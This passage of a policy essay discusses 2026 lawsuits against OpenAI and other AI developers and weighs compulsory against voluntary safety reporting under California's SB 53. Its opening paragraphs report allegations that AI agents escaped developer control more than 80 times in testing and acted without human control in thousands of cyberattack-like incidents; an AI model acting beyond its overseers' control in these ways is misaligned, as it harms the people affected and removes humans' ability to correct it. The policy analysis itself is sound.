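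On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

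OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had been transparent about the incidents and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. It said the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported on them. Like NASA's counts, the figure of 80 is a minimum, and readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI loses control more often than developers that have given no figure.

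Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that several of the companies were investigating thousands of cyberattacks and similar events in which their models acted without human control. If the allegation is true, the incidents disclosed so far are a small share of the total.

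### The case against compulsion

Compulsory reports can become less candid because companies can be punished for what they promise in them. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate frameworks for legal purposes and kept their voluntary ones. A legislature could respond by specifying what a framework must contain, but AI may change too quickly for such rules to stay useful. Gallagher cites policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that technologists should lead in setting standards. An expert body like the one that writes accounting standards could update the requirements more easily than a legislature could, though companies would lobby it too.

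Another objection is that developers will fill in the forms but disclose little. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that SB 53 requires quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, which could make the important information hard to find. Regulators could let developers report "no change" in one line and require specific facts about each test, such as the model version, the threshold and whether the model crossed it.

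A duty to publish results can also discourage testing, because a developer that never runs a test has nothing bad to report. Requiring the tests themselves solves this for known dangers. The duty to publish could still discourage developers from looking for new dangers, so a law might let them report exploratory tests confidentially at first.

Developers can address part of the security objection by sending sensitive details to a government instead of publishing them. But a government archive of every developer's weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies, so regulators should collect only what they need and can protect.

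Small developers would find compulsory reporting hardest to afford. SB 53's revenue threshold spares them most of the work, but a company with little revenue can still release a dangerous model, especially if it publishes the weights. Excusing small developers from writing long documents makes more sense than excusing them from stating whether they tested for the worst dangers. A government could also test their models itself.

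Supporters of voluntary reporting can add that it doesn't have to wait for legislation and can reach companies in countries where a Californian regulator has little power. Readers can also learn from a developer's choice to publish, which they can't do when publishing is compulsory. In the industry of 20, a developer that chooses to publish has a 90% chance of complying, compared with 30% for one that stays silent. If a law made all 20 publish the same empty statement, readers would have only the industry-wide rate of 60% by which to judge each developer.

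Compulsory reporting improves on voluntary reporting only if the reports contain results and someone checks them. The most defensible duty for AI developers is narrow. They would have to state publicly which dangerous abilities they tested for and whether the model crossed each threshold, and give the supporting evidence to a regulator. A developer whose model failed a test would then have to admit the failure, break the law openly or lie to someone who can demand the evidence. A government that can't check such statements would do better to start with a comply-or-explain rule, because outsiders can check some of the reasons developers give for not complying.
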